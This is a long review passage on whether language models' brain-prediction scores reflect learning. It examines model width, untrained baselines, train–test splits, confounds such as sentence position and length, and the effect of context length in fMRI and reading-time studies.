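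Models in a family trained on the same text still differ in width. The largest GPT-Neo model supplies 6,144 activations per word to the regression, eight times as many as the smallest. Its higher brain score could come from those extra predictors or from what it has learned about language.

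## Controlled tests of the size effect: feature count, untrained models and data splits

A regression can predict new brain activity better simply because it has more predictors, even when they come from an untrained network. This happens when each predictor carries a little information about the text, as the activations of an untrained language model do. A hundred columns of random numbers unrelated to the text account for about half the variance in a fitting set of 200 data points, but they don't predict new data.

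### How width alone can raise a brain score

Engineers have used such traces since the early 2000s, in a technique called reservoir computing. They feed a sequence into a large network with fixed random weights and train only a linear readout of its activations. The network mixes each input with the ones before it, so its activations hold an imprecise record of the recent past, and the readout can extract the parts relevant to the task. Researchers do much the same thing when they fit a regression from an untrained language model to a brain recording.

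In a hypothetical example, 8,192 independent, equally variable properties describe the last few seconds of a story, such as which words occurred, how long they were and how fast they came. A voxel responds to one fixed mixture of these properties, and each activation in a random network is a different mixture with random weights. With plenty of noiseless data, a regression on *k* activations explains on average *k*/8,192 of the voxel's variance, and the brain score is roughly the square root of that share. A width of 512, as in Pythia-70M, gives 6 per cent of the variance and a score of 0.25. The 2,048 activations of the 1.0B model give 25 per cent and 0.50, and the 5,120 of the 12B model give 62.5 per cent and 0.79. The score roughly triples from the narrowest network to the widest, although all of them are random.

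Real brain recordings are noisy and the properties of real text are correlated, so the actual figures would be quite different. But a score that rises with model size across a family isn't enough to show whether the gain comes from learning or from width. To separate the two, researchers have either given every model the same number of predictors or compared each model with an untrained copy of itself.

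### Untrained copies as a baseline

An untrained copy of a model supplies as many predictors as the trained model, so its score measures how much the regression gains from the model's features before the model has learned anything. Earlier comparisons of trained and untrained models that predict the next word went up to about 1.6 billion parameters. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2026) extended them to 66 billion.

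Lin and colleagues first reproduced the usual result, using the final-layer activations of 25 trained models to predict five datasets. The models came from five families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3) and had widths from 768 to 9,216. Only two of the datasets contain brain recordings. The other three contain reading times, which psychologists use to measure how hard each word is to process. The regressions also included a simple baseline, the position of the word in its sentence or, for the Pereira data, the position and length of the sentence. Lin and colleagues subtracted the baseline's own score. Their second experiment used seven Pythia models from 70M to 12B, each in its trained and untrained form, with activations from four depths.

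| Dataset | Measure | People | Score rises with size, 25 trained models | Gain from training falls to about zero, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading time | 181 | Yes | No |
| Dundee | Eye fixation time | 10 | No | No |
| Provo | Eye fixation time | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| Natural Stories fMRI | fMRI while listening | 78 | No | Yes |
| Pereira | fMRI while reading | 8 and 6, in two experiments | Yes | Yes |

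The untrained Pythia models also improved with size. The trend was significant at all four depths on every dataset except the Natural Stories fMRI data, where it was significant only a quarter of the way through the network. Trained models scored higher than untrained ones and also generally improved with size, but the gap between the two shrank as size increased.

Lin and colleagues tested this gap on five datasets at four depths. They report that it shrank significantly with model size in 14 of the 20 tests, and the slopes in the other six were also negative. On three datasets, the gain from training fell to about zero at a few billion parameters. The pattern hardly changed when they measured explained variance instead of correlation, or when they added a ridge penalty to the regression (13 to 15 of the 20 tests were significant). Untrained copies of the original 25 models gave similar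 results.

Most of the significant tests were on reading times. Judging by the exceptions Lin and colleagues list, at most four of the eight tests on brain recordings were significant, three of them on the Natural Stories data and one on Pereira. Their overall p-value, below 0.001, comes from a binomial test that treats the 20 results as independent. Results from four depths of the same models on the same data are not independent, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

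The gap seems unlikely to shrink just because large models have little room left to improve. Lin and colleagues checked this on the two datasets for which they had noise ceilings, 0.76 for the self-paced reading times and 0.32 for Pereira. On the reading times, the gap shrank even though every model was far below the ceiling. On Pereira, only the trained 12B model reached the ceiling, at three quarters of its depth, and the gap had already closed among smaller models well below it. A regression on sentence position and length alone, without any language model, scored 0.149 on Pereira, which is 47 per cent of the ceiling.

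A more serious worry about Pereira is that part of the rise among untrained models could come from the regression method. Lin and colleagues fitted the regression to about 308 sentences per person in one experiment and 195 in the other, using between 512 and 5,120 predictors from the Pythia models. Without a penalty, a regression does worst on new data when it has about as many predictors as data points, and it tends to improve again as predictors are added, a pattern called double descent. The wider a Pythia model is, the further it is from this worst point. The penalties that Lin and colleagues tried, 0.1 and 1, are too weak to change this much. With standardised predictors, the average squared singular value is about equal to the width, so a penalty of 1 shrinks the weights in an average direction by less than 0.2%. The usual search over many penalty values would have allowed a far stronger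 one.

### The same number of units from every model

AlKhamissi and colleagues instead fixed the number of predictors, with a procedure neuroscientists use to find a person's language network. They gave each model sentences and lists of non-words, and selected the 128 units from anywhere in the model that responded most selectively to the sentences. Every regression then had 128 predictors, whether the model had 14 million parameters or 6.9 billion.

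They tested eight Pythia models on five datasets. Many studies use three of these: the Pereira data, the Fedorenko data (electrode recordings of five people reading 52 eight-word sentences) and the Blank data (fMRI of five people listening to eight stories). The fourth, by Tuckute and colleagues, contains the average response of five people's language networks to 1,000 six-word sentences. The fifth contains fMRI recordings of five people listening to two stories from the large Narratives collection.

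Larger models did not score reliably higher. Selecting 1,024 or 4,096 units raised the average slightly but barely changed the ranking of the models. In the main text of the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues call size "not a reliable predictor" of brain scores once the number of features is equal. In one passage of the appendix, however, they still describe a decline in the average score from the 1B model to the 6.9B, as they did in the first version of the paper, while in another they state that size has no influence. The decline is based on four models, each trained once, and they report no significance test for it, so it is safer to conclude only that larger size did not improve the scores.

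The average may also be poorly suited to detecting an effect of size. AlKhamissi and colleagues average the normalised scores from five datasets, and these scores can differ widely. Their breakdown for SmolLM2-360M, a small model from another family, gives scores at the end of training of 1.05 on Pereira, 0.82 on Fedorenko, 0.63 on Tuckute, 0.13 on Blank and 0.05 on Narratives. Pereira and Fedorenko supply 70 per cent of the average. If the Pythia models show a similar pattern, Blank and Narratives contribute almost nothing to their average, although these are the two datasets with long stories, where a larger model might have the greatest advantage.

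### Fifty components, and why the controls disagree

Some size effects remain when every model has the same number of predictors, which is the main evidence against the feature-count explanation. Hong and colleagues still found higher scores for larger models after reducing each model's features to 50 principal components. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found a growing left-right difference only in trained models, which also suggests that more than width is involved.

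So one way of equalising the number of predictors removes the size effect, and another way leaves it in place. Each control throws away different information:

| Control | Holds equal | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 principal components | Number of predictors | The directions in which activations vary most over the text | Directions with little variation |
| 128 selected units | Number of predictors | Single activations that respond more to sentences than to non-words | All other units, and most of any pattern spread over many units |
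| Subtracting the untrained score | Width, depth and input text | All activations | Any part of the score that a random network can match |

Suppose a larger model learns to track who is speaking in a story, and this information is spread over several thousand units. If it makes the activations vary a lot, the first 50 principal components will capture it. Each of the 128 selected units will hold only a small part of it. Now suppose the larger model has also learned some grammatical constructions that occur only a few times in the text. These produce little variation, so principal component analysis will probably drop them, though the full set of activations still contains them. A random network could not match either skill, so both would count as effects of training after subtraction, provided the regression had enough data to find them.

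Selecting a fixed number of units also keeps a smaller share of a larger model. In the 14M model, which has six layers of 128 outputs, 128 units are a sixth of the total. In the 6.9B model, which has 32 layers of 4,096 outputs, they are about a thousandth. AlKhamissi and colleagues consider this fair because experimenters also select a limited part of the brain, and because a large model has many abilities besides language. It would be unfair if large models spread the same linguistic information over more units.

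Choosing units by comparing sentences with non-words has a further problem. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, points out that this comparison tends to pick brain areas with uniformly high activity during sentences, whereas a brain score depends on how activity differs between sentences. By the same reasoning, a model unit that responds strongly and equally to all sentences would be selected but would be useless as a predictor.

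Principal components capture the directions with the most variation, which may have nothing to do with language. One component might mostly reflect position in the text. Using the same number of components for every model also doesn't prove that training caused the remaining size effect. To show that, researchers would have to reduce untrained models to 50 components as well and find that their scores do not rise with model size.

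The recordings differ too. Hong and colleagues used half an hour of continuous speech and selected responsive electrodes, while AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over datasets of mostly short, separate sentences. No one has yet reported all three controls on the same recordings, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the controls and how much from the data.

### Is it fair to subtract the untrained score?

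Subtracting an untrained network's score from that of a trained network with the same architecture is a fair way to test whether training improves prediction. Lin and colleagues go further and conclude that training contributes less as models grow and that the mismatch between language models and human readers gets worse. That doesn't follow, because larger untrained models can score higher by capturing things that even the smallest trained model already captured.

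Suppose that information about individual words accounts for 8 per cent of a voxel's variance, and that every trained model captures all of it. An untrained network of width *k* captures *k*/8,192 of it, as in the earlier example. Training also supplies something that no random network has, such as the meaning of whole phrases, and larger models have more of it:

| Width | Variance explained, untrained | Variance explained, trained | Difference | Part that only training supplies |
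|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.5% | 9.0% | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| 2,048 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 5,120 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The difference falls by more than a third, while the part that comes only from training doubles. All the scores are low, so they would pass a ceiling check.

An untrained network carries real information about words. It gives each word its own random vector, so a regression can learn the typical brain response to any word that occurs often enough. A wider network lets the regression distinguish more words. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one therefore removes some linguistic information along with the artefacts.

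However, the gap in the example can't reach zero. If trained models captured everything that untrained ones do and more, the gap would always be at least as large as the part of the score that only training supplies. The gap of about zero on three of the datasets is therefore harder to explain away than the shrinking gap. Training may add nothing on those datasets, or trained and untrained models may reach the same score by predicting different parts of the brain signal. For example, a trained model might score 0.20 through word meaning and an untrained one 0.20 through word position, and subtracting the scores would give zero. Lin and colleagues compared the scores separately, but researchers can test for this by putting both sets of activations into one regression. If the joint score exceeds 0.20, the two models explain different parts of the signal.

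They also used only the activations of each sentence's last word for the Pereira data. On that dataset, this works less well than adding up or averaging the activations of all the words, the other two common choices, according to *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). The comparison may therefore have underestimated the trained models.

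Lin and colleagues suggest that very large random networks might be preferable to trained language models as models of how readers form expectations. Their results hardly support this, since training still helped at every size on two of the three reading-time datasets. They also make a more modest and sensible recommendation that every study of this kind should report scores for untrained models.

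### How the split between fitting and test data changes the score

All these comparisons depend on the score reflecting something about language. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this by giving models random strings of tokens, and the regression score fell sharply. But untrained models given real text scored higher than trained models given random tokens. Part of the score must therefore come from something in the real text that a network can pass on without having learned any English.

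Scores depend heavily on how researchers split the data. The Pereira passages cover 24 topics in each experiment. If researchers assign sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, the regression is often fitted on the neighbours of a test sentence. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics instead, the raw scores of trained models fell by half, and those of untrained models fell further but remained well above zero.

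Neighbouring sentences are a problem because brain activity drifts slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a set of predictors based only on this resemblance. The predictors contain no information about the words, and simply take similar values for sentences from the same passage and unrelated values for sentences from different passages. When sentences were assigned at random to training and test sets, they predicted the Pereira data better than GPT2-XL, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also accounted for 82 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63 per cent in the other. They cannot predict responses to passages held out in full, because their values for those passages are unrelated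 to the ones used in training.

A random split can also reverse the ranking of a model's layers. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best when sentences were split at random, but the middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Random splits can presumably distort the ranking of models too.

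For the Pereira dataset, Lin and colleagues followed the procedure of *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which compared 43 models and is probably the most influential study in the field. Hadidi and colleagues identify it as one of eight studies that assigned samples to training and test sets at random. If Lin and colleagues did the same, much of the Pereira score could come from recognising the passage. A wide untrained network can do that about as well as a trained one, so a gap of zero between the two would not be surprising.

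Their other datasets may have a similar problem. They assigned the Natural Stories fMRI data to the fitting and test sets in 30-second chunks, so a test chunk can directly follow a fitting chunk. In the reading-time data, many people read the same sentences. If one person's times for a sentence were in the fitting set and another's were in the test set, a wide network could predict the test times by telling sentences apart, without representing what makes them hard to read.

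Most of the studies that found an effect of size do not have this problem. Nastase, a co-author of the study by Hong and colleagues, accepts the criticism of random splits but warns against extending it to the whole field. Nastase lists that study among those that held out continuous stretches of the recording, and Antonello and colleagues among those that tested on separate stories. Hadidi and colleagues agree that the error is uncommon elsewhere, having found it in one of the 28 studies of other datasets they reviewed.

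Continuous stretches do not fully separate the test data from the fitting data, because a model's activations at the start of a test stretch still reflect the preceding words, which belong to the fitting data. Nastase mentions stricter options, such as clearing the model's context at each boundary or testing only on words that never occur in the fitting data.

### How much of the score simple predictors can explain

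An untrained GPT2-XL scored above zero on the Pereira dataset even with whole passages held out. Feghhi and colleagues traced this to the length of the sentences and their position in the passage. Together these accounted for 98 per cent of what the untrained model explained in one experiment and all of it in the other.

Feghhi and colleagues also worked out how a random network encodes sentence length. Each layer of GPT2-XL applies a function that turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average. They summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences got larger totals. The encoding of position has a simpler explanation. GPT-2 models add a fixed vector to each token according to its place in the input, and even with random values this gives sentences at the same place in different passages similar activations.

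The trained model contained more, but surprisingly little of it depended on context. Feghhi and colleagues added increasingly complex predictors and calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL they could account for:

| Predictors, each row adding to the one above | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39% | 61% |
| Fixed word vectors | 81% | 90% |
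| Word senses | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

A fixed word vector is the same wherever the word occurs, so it doesn't use context. Feghhi and colleagues did use some context when they replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for, but the result held without that step. After they included these vectors, at most a fifth of what GPT2-XL explained could depend on how words combine. The advantages one would expect of a larger model lie mostly in that remainder.

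Feghhi and colleagues also analysed the Fedorenko and Blank data, and Hadidi and colleagues later repeated the work on all three datasets. In the Pereira data, three features accounted for over 85 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained. These were position, the number of words in each sentence and a standard set of fixed word vectors. In the Fedorenko data, a word's position in its sentence alone accounted for over 80 per cent. In the Blank data, position and word rate accounted for nearly everything GPT2-XL explained, but this was very little, as Feghhi and colleagues had found that the model did no better than chance. Three other models, including a 3-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3.2 family, gave similar results.

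The models' rankings also differed between datasets. If larger models were generally more similar to the brain, the same models should tend to do well on the Pereira, Fedorenko and Blank datasets. With proper splits, and with fixed word vectors left out of the comparison, Hadidi and colleagues found a significant correlation between datasets across 42 models in only one of nine cases. Either the differences between language models on these datasets are mostly noise, or doing well on each dataset depends on something different.

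These findings may explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues found no effect of model size. Hadidi and colleagues examined three of the five datasets in that study, and in the two that dominate the average, position, length and single words explain most of the score. A model with 70 million parameters can represent these features almost as well as one with 6.9 billion, so a larger model may gain little on these datasets.

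Hadidi and colleagues note that overfitting could hold back larger models in particular, because they studied only five to ten people per dataset and no more than a few hundred sentences in the Pereira experiments. Word position can also be confounded with meaning. In the Fedorenko data, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who recorded it interpreted the rise as people gradually building up the sentence's meaning. A predictor that encodes word position would account for this rise even if meaning caused it. Nastase adds that the Schrimpf datasets are unusual, and that an effect missing from them could still appear in long recordings of natural stories.

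Single words may also matter a great deal in longer recordings. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used whole-brain fMRI data from people who listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. In all three languages, language models predicted activity in a wide network of brain areas. But the researchers conclude that prediction scores reveal less about shared computation than many have assumed, and raise the possibility that they mainly reflect word meanings that both brains and models represent. In that case, larger models could still have an advantage if they represent word meanings better.

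### A stricter standard

Jia (2026) gives the harshest assessment so far in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, concluding that prediction scores cannot settle whether they do. Jia requires a model to pass four tests. First, its activations must predict the brain better than a simple baseline and the best of several controls. Second, its pattern of scores across brain sites must resemble the pattern that one brain site shows with the others. Third, removing one kind of information from the model, such as sentence boundaries, must harm the prediction of matching brain signals more than the prediction of other signals. Fourth, its score must be reasonably close to the level at which brain recordings predict each other.

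The controls for the prediction test include random features with the same number of dimensions as the model, random features that drift as slowly as the model's, and the model's own activations shifted in time. Jia applied the four tests to two sets of intracranial recordings and one set of MEG recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the tests. An artificial signal that Jia planted in the data passed all four, so the tests can be passed in principle.

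Jia attributes the models' apparent successes to the controls, but the models mostly had little success. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test had a positive correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. One of the datasets was the podcast recordings of Zada and colleagues. Hong and colleagues obtained clearly positive scores from patients who heard the same podcast, which suggests that Jia's processed data or choice of recording sites made the signal hard to find. The result also depends heavily on the MEG dataset, which supplied 134 of the 146 final comparisons.

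Some of the controls are more similar to the model being tested than the word "control" suggests. One of them swaps the labels of a model's layers, so each layer is compared with another layer of the same trained model. Neighbouring layers have similar activations and should predict almost equally well. If a model scores below this control, the test has not shown that one particular layer matters, but the model's score may still come from language. Comparing each model with the best of several controls also makes the test hard to pass when all the scores are close to zero, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than a single one.

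The random features with matched dimensions are the control most relevant to size, since they address the same concern as Lin and colleagues' untrained copies, but Jia did not use them to test the size effect. Jia's models ranged from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, all below the few billion parameters at which Lin and colleagues saw the gain from training disappear.

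## Experiments that change how much preceding text the model receives

Researchers can test the effect of context more cleanly than the effect of size, because they can keep the same model and change only how much text they give it. The same layer of the same model always has the same number of features, so feature count can't explain a difference between two of its scores.

### How researchers shorten the context

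A story might contain the passage "The canoe had drifted all night. At dawn the two boys saw it resting against the bank." For a context length of two words, the researcher gives the model only "against the bank", where "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial bank. With ten words, the model receives the whole second sentence, but not what "it" refers to. With all sixteen preceding words, the input includes the canoe, so the activations for "bank" can reflect a riverbank. The researcher repeats this for every word in the story, fits a separate regression for each context length and compares the brain scores.

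In these experiments, the model's weights, layers, training text and number of features stay the same. For example, the smallest GPT-2 has 768 activations per layer for the word "bank" whether it receives two preceding words or several hundred.

Changing the amount of preceding text changes more than the information available to the model. A model trained on long passages may behave oddly when it receives only three words, so a low score with short inputs can reflect unfamiliar input as well as missing information. The word's position in the input also changes, and models encode position. Longer inputs also make activations change more slowly from one word to the next, which can affect the score if the brain recording drifts.

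In an fMRI study, the regression can use information about several words even at a context length of zero, when the model processes each word alone. In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) showed people two words a second and took an image every two seconds. They predicted each image from the activations belonging to the four images before it, so the regression always received information about 16 words. At a context length of zero, it could add up the effects of those words but could not represent how one word changes the meaning of another. Any gain from a longer context in such a study is in addition to what the regression can predict from the separate words.

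### Gains from the first few dozen words

Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating context into language encoding models for fMRI*, gave a network between 0 and 19 preceding words and used its activations to predict people's fMRI responses to spoken stories. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent design that processes one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size record of the earlier words. Its activations predicted responses better than standard word vectors in nearly every brain area. By varying the amount of context and supplying distorted context, Jain and Huth showed that the gain came both from the LSTM's better vectors for single words and from the preceding text.

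Toneva and Wehbe applied the same idea to larger networks, using fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* about 5,200 words long. They tested ELMo, which consists of LSTMs, and two transformers, BERT and Transformer-XL. Transformer-XL carries activations over from one segment of text to the next, so it can use words from further back. They used the regression's predictions to decide which of two 40-second stretches a person had been reading, and measured accuracy instead of a brain score. Guessing would be right half the time.

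In all three models, the middle layers did best once the input was longer than 15 words. The deepest layers improved sharply over the first ten words or so and then got worse. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the researchers added more text. Recurrence alone doesn't explain this, because ELMo is also recurrent and its performance fell with long inputs.

Other studies suggest that the deepest layers gain least from distant words. *Deep language algorithms predict semantic comprehension from brain activity* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2022) found that extra context raised brain scores more in the eighth layer of a 12-layer GPT-2 than in the twelfth. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* (2025), a study of people holding conversations, found a significant negative interaction between context length and layer depth. These results fit Hong and colleagues'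 suggestion that a model's last layers specialise in predicting the next token. They also mean that a study using only the final layer could miss a benefit from context in the model's middle layers.

Toneva and Wehbe replaced the learned attention in one BERT layer at a time with equal attention to every word. This improved predictions of brain activity from the first six layers for contexts of up to 25 words, but worsened predictions from most of the deeper layers. BERT's early layers evidently combine words in a way that is less like the brain's than a plain average is.

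Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, trained separate GPT-2 models on sequences of 5, 15 and 45 tokens, then gave each model inputs of the length it was trained on so that short inputs would not be unfamiliar. A drawback is that the weights differ between conditions, so the models may also have learned different things about individual words. The researchers used fMRI recordings of 51 people who had listened to *The Little Prince*, in which an average sentence has 15 tokens. Going from 5 to 15 tokens adds roughly the rest of the sentence, and going from 15 to 45 adds about two more sentences. Both steps significantly improved prediction of brain activity, but in different parts of the brain.

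### Brain regions integrate language over different timescales

Earlier work had given good reason to expect such regional differences. Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011), in *Topographic mapping of a hierarchy of temporal receptive windows using a narrated story*, played people a story in its normal order and with its words, sentences or paragraphs scrambled, and measured how similar brain responses were across listeners. Auditory areas responded similarly across listeners even when the words were in random order. Inferior frontal and temporo-parietal areas did so only when sentences or whole paragraphs were intact.

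A brain region's temporal receptive window is the stretch of preceding input that affects its response. Giving a model a whole page of text should not improve its match to a region with a window of a few words, but it might improve its match to a region that responds to the plot. An average over the cortex can hide a better match in one region if the match is worse in another.

The results of Pasquiou and colleagues broadly follow this pattern:

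| Comparison | Where prediction improved most | Significant voxels by hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens against fixed word vectors | Supramarginal gyri, posterior middle temporal gyrus, precuneus, posterior cingulate cortex | 1.6 times as many on the left |
| 15 tokens against 5 | Left middle frontal and right superior frontal gyri, dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, precuneus, posterior cingulate cortex | No ratio given |
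| 45 tokens against 15 | Posterior cingulate cortex on both sides, then the precuneus, frontal and temporal areas on the right | 2.8 times as many on the right |

The precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain, benefited at every step. The left-right ratios are less certain than they look, because they are based on counts of voxels that passed a significance threshold. If the effect is slightly weaker on one side, many voxels there can fall just short of the threshold, which turns a small difference into a large ratio. The comparison in the top row also changes the type of model, from fixed word vectors (GloVe) to a transformer.

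Caucheteux and colleagues found a similar contrast between auditory and parietal cortex. They used brain recordings from 101 people who listened to short stories and then answered questions about them. People whose brain activity GPT-2 predicted better tended to understand the stories better (r = 0.50 across 237 pairs of a person and a story). When GPT-2 could use more distant words, this relation became stronger in the angular gyrus, a parietal region, and slightly weaker in Heschl's gyrus, the first cortical area to receive input from the ears.

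Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found a comparable gradient for films in *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing*, using brain recordings from four viewers. Lengthening the clips from 3 to 24 seconds raised a video-and-sound model's normalised brain score from 0.67 to 0.94. Clips of 6 seconds were usually best for the posterior temporal lobe, and the longest clips for the posterior cingulate cortex.

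Some evidence doesn't fit a simple progression from auditory cortex upwards. Blank and Fedorenko (2020) compared areas within the language network and found no evidence that their temporal receptive windows differ. These windows may therefore differ mainly between auditory cortex, the language network and the regions beyond it. *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning* compared recordings of 27 listeners with two measures derived from GPT-2, rather than with its activations, using 15 to 90 seconds of text as context. One measure was surprisal, and the other, saliency, estimates how important each context word is. Saliency explained activity in the left superior and middle temporal gyri only for the longer stretches of text, although these regions are not usually associated with the slowest integration.

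The best context length also depends on what people are reading. The conference poster *Context Affects Model-to-Brain Alignment in Language Comprehension* (Negi and Deniz, 2025) compared isolated words, isolated sentences and whole narratives, all based on the same 11 spoken stories. People read the words one at a time in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers gave BERT 0, 5, 10 or 20 tokens of context. They included measures of visual motion in the regression so that brain responses to words flickering on the screen would not be mistaken for responses to language.

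When people read isolated words, fixed word vectors predicted their brain activity better than BERT's activations did at every context length except zero. For sentences and narratives, BERT's middle and late layers predicted it better than fixed vectors, given any context. Many voxels in inferior frontal and prefrontal cortex were predicted best with 5 or 10 tokens of context for sentences, but 20 for narratives. More text makes BERT's activations more like the reader's brain activity only if the reader is also using that text. People reading unrelated words have little reason to combine them, but BERT combines them anyway, and its activations become less like the readers' brain activity.

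The longest input was 20 tokens, so the preferred length for narratives could be well above 20. The same limitation applies to the study by Pasquiou and colleagues, which tested inputs of up to 45 tokens.

### Does the gain continue over hundreds of words?

Caucheteux and colleagues limited how far back GPT-2's attention could reach and found that brain scores kept rising as the limit increased from about 300 words to about 1,000. The increase at the last step was significant (p < 0.0001), but the paper's text reports only that the difference was above zero. With 237 pairs of a person and a story, even a very small difference can be significant if it is consistent. The pairs are also less independent than such a test assumes, because there were only seven stories and many people heard the same one.

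GPT-2's input never exceeded 1,024 tokens, which is usually fewer than 1,000 English words, so the longest context was probably somewhat shorter than the paper suggests. Some of the stories also lasted only about four minutes. At 150 words a minute, such a story has 600 words, and half of them have fewer than 300 words before them, so raising the limit from 300 to 1,000 words does not change the model's input for that half. Most of the evidence for very long contexts must therefore come from the later parts of the longer stories.

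Limiting a model's attention may also restrict it less than limiting its input. If each layer can attend only to the previous 10 words but the model still receives the full text, each layer can draw on text 10 words further back than the layer before it. By the eighth layer, a word's activations could reflect text up to 80 words earlier. If an experimenter instead cuts the input to 10 words, earlier text cannot affect the activations.

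The conversation study reports an inverted U, in which prediction improved with context length and then declined. Its statistical model included context length and its square, and the squared term was negative (p = 0.003). The negative term shows that the curve bends downwards, which would also happen if prediction rose quickly and then stayed flat. To establish a decline, the scores at the longest contexts would have to be reliably lower than those at the peak.

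In *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks*, Tikochinski, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) gave the most direct challenge to the benefits of long contexts. They used fMRI recordings of 219 people listening to stories. Language models predicted brain activity well only when the input was no longer than a few dozen words. With longer inputs, the models' activations for the current word predicted brain activity less well, even though these inputs contained everything in the shorter ones.

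The researchers suggested that the problem was the form in which the model receives the past. A transformer can attend to every word in its window at once, including the exact wording of a sentence from several minutes ago. A listener hears the words one after another and soon forgets most of the wording. They therefore built an alternative, which they call an incremental-context model. It combines two kinds of input:

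1. The most recent short stretch of the story, word for word.
2. A summary of everything before it, which is updated as the story continues.

Suppose the boys in the canoe passage return to the same bank ten minutes later. A long-window model would receive all the words in between, while the incremental model would receive the latest sentence or two and a summary. That summary might record only that two boys found a drifting canoe and are looking for its owner.

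This model predicted activity significantly better in higher-order regions that integrate information over long timescales. Predictions from short windows had been poor there because the windows left out earlier text. The improvement suggests that these regions carry information from much earlier in the story, in a condensed form that a linear regression can't easily extract from a transformer's activations for a long text.

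In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2023) had already explained why full context might either help or hurt. Earlier text should affect a model's activations for a sentence in some of the same ways as it affects a person's response. But people don't retain detailed representations of earlier wording, so the activations of a model that does may reflect details that no longer affect the person. The summary model still lets earlier text influence the activations, but retains less detail about its wording.

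The summary could have helped even if the brain builds nothing like a running summary. It may state outright what the original story only implies, such as a character's aim. It also changes slowly, as do the signals in the regions where it helped, which could explain the improvement. A summary taken from the wrong part of the story would help test this second explanation, because it would change just as slowly but contain the wrong information.

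These findings conflict with those of Caucheteux and colleagues only for long contexts. In nearly all the studies, some context is better than none for connected text, and most of the clear gains come within a few dozen words. Beyond that, the small average gain in GPT-2 may depend on the layer, the regions included and how the researchers limited the context.

### Slow activations and slow drift in the recordings

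A longer context also makes activations change more slowly, and this could raise a brain score for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose that part of a model's activations is just the average of the vectors for the last *k* words. Two such averages taken *d* words apart have *k* − *d* words in common. If the words are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between the averages is 1 − *d*/*k*, or zero when *d* is larger than *k*. At 2.5 words a second, that gives:

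| Words in the average | Correlation after 2 seconds | Correlation after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Real activations also depend heavily on the current word, so they change faster than this. But a model with a long input can have a slow component that a model with a short input lacks.

fMRI signals drift over tens of seconds and minutes, and a slow predictor can fit this drift in the data used for fitting. By itself that doesn't raise the score on new data, because the drift in one scan usually has nothing to do with the drift in another. It can raise the score if the test data directly follow the fitting data, which is the problem with data splits described earlier. It can also do so if every scan drifts in the same way.

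Antonello and colleagues found that scores were inflated at the start of their stories, a case of shared drift. They list several possible causes, including the scanner's magnetisation settling to a steady state and the brain adapting to the sound. The inflation was greatest for speech models and the early layers of language models, and tended to be weaker for later language-model layers. Comparisons of context length are especially vulnerable to this drift because the length of the input can track how long the scan has been running. With a limit of 10 words, it stops doing so after about four seconds of speech, when every input reaches the same length. With a limit of 1,000 words, the input keeps growing for more than six minutes.

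Removing the drift can also remove real brain activity. Antonello and colleagues subtracted slow changes from the brain signal using a filter with a 120-second window, which removes most fluctuations slower than about two minutes, whatever their source. If a brain region changed its activity gradually over five minutes of plot, the filter would remove much of that change, leaving less for a model with a very long context to predict.

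Two of the experiments provide evidence that drift is not the whole explanation. When Negi and Deniz used isolated words, longer inputs should also have made BERT's activations change more slowly, which should have raised the score if slowness were enough. Yet adding context did not bring the activations up to the level of fixed word vectors. The inputs were short, however, so this is evidence only against drift as an explanation of gains within the first 20 tokens.

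The other evidence comes from people listening to one speaker while ignoring another. *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context* compared brain recordings with the tenth layer of Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The model received 1, 5, 10, 15 or 50 tokens, or the whole preceding text. Context improved prediction of the brain recordings for both speakers, but the benefit stopped at a shorter context length for the ignored speaker. The two voices played at the same time, so any drift in the recording was the same for both and would not by itself explain this difference. The study shows separate curves for only three listeners, so it would be good to test the result in a larger group.

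Testing an untrained copy of the model at each context length would be a further check, because its activations also change more slowly as the inputs grow. If the trained model gains more from a longer context than the untrained copy does, slow change alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The Mistral study included a version with random weights for a similar reason, to check that its correlations did not come from the model's design alone.

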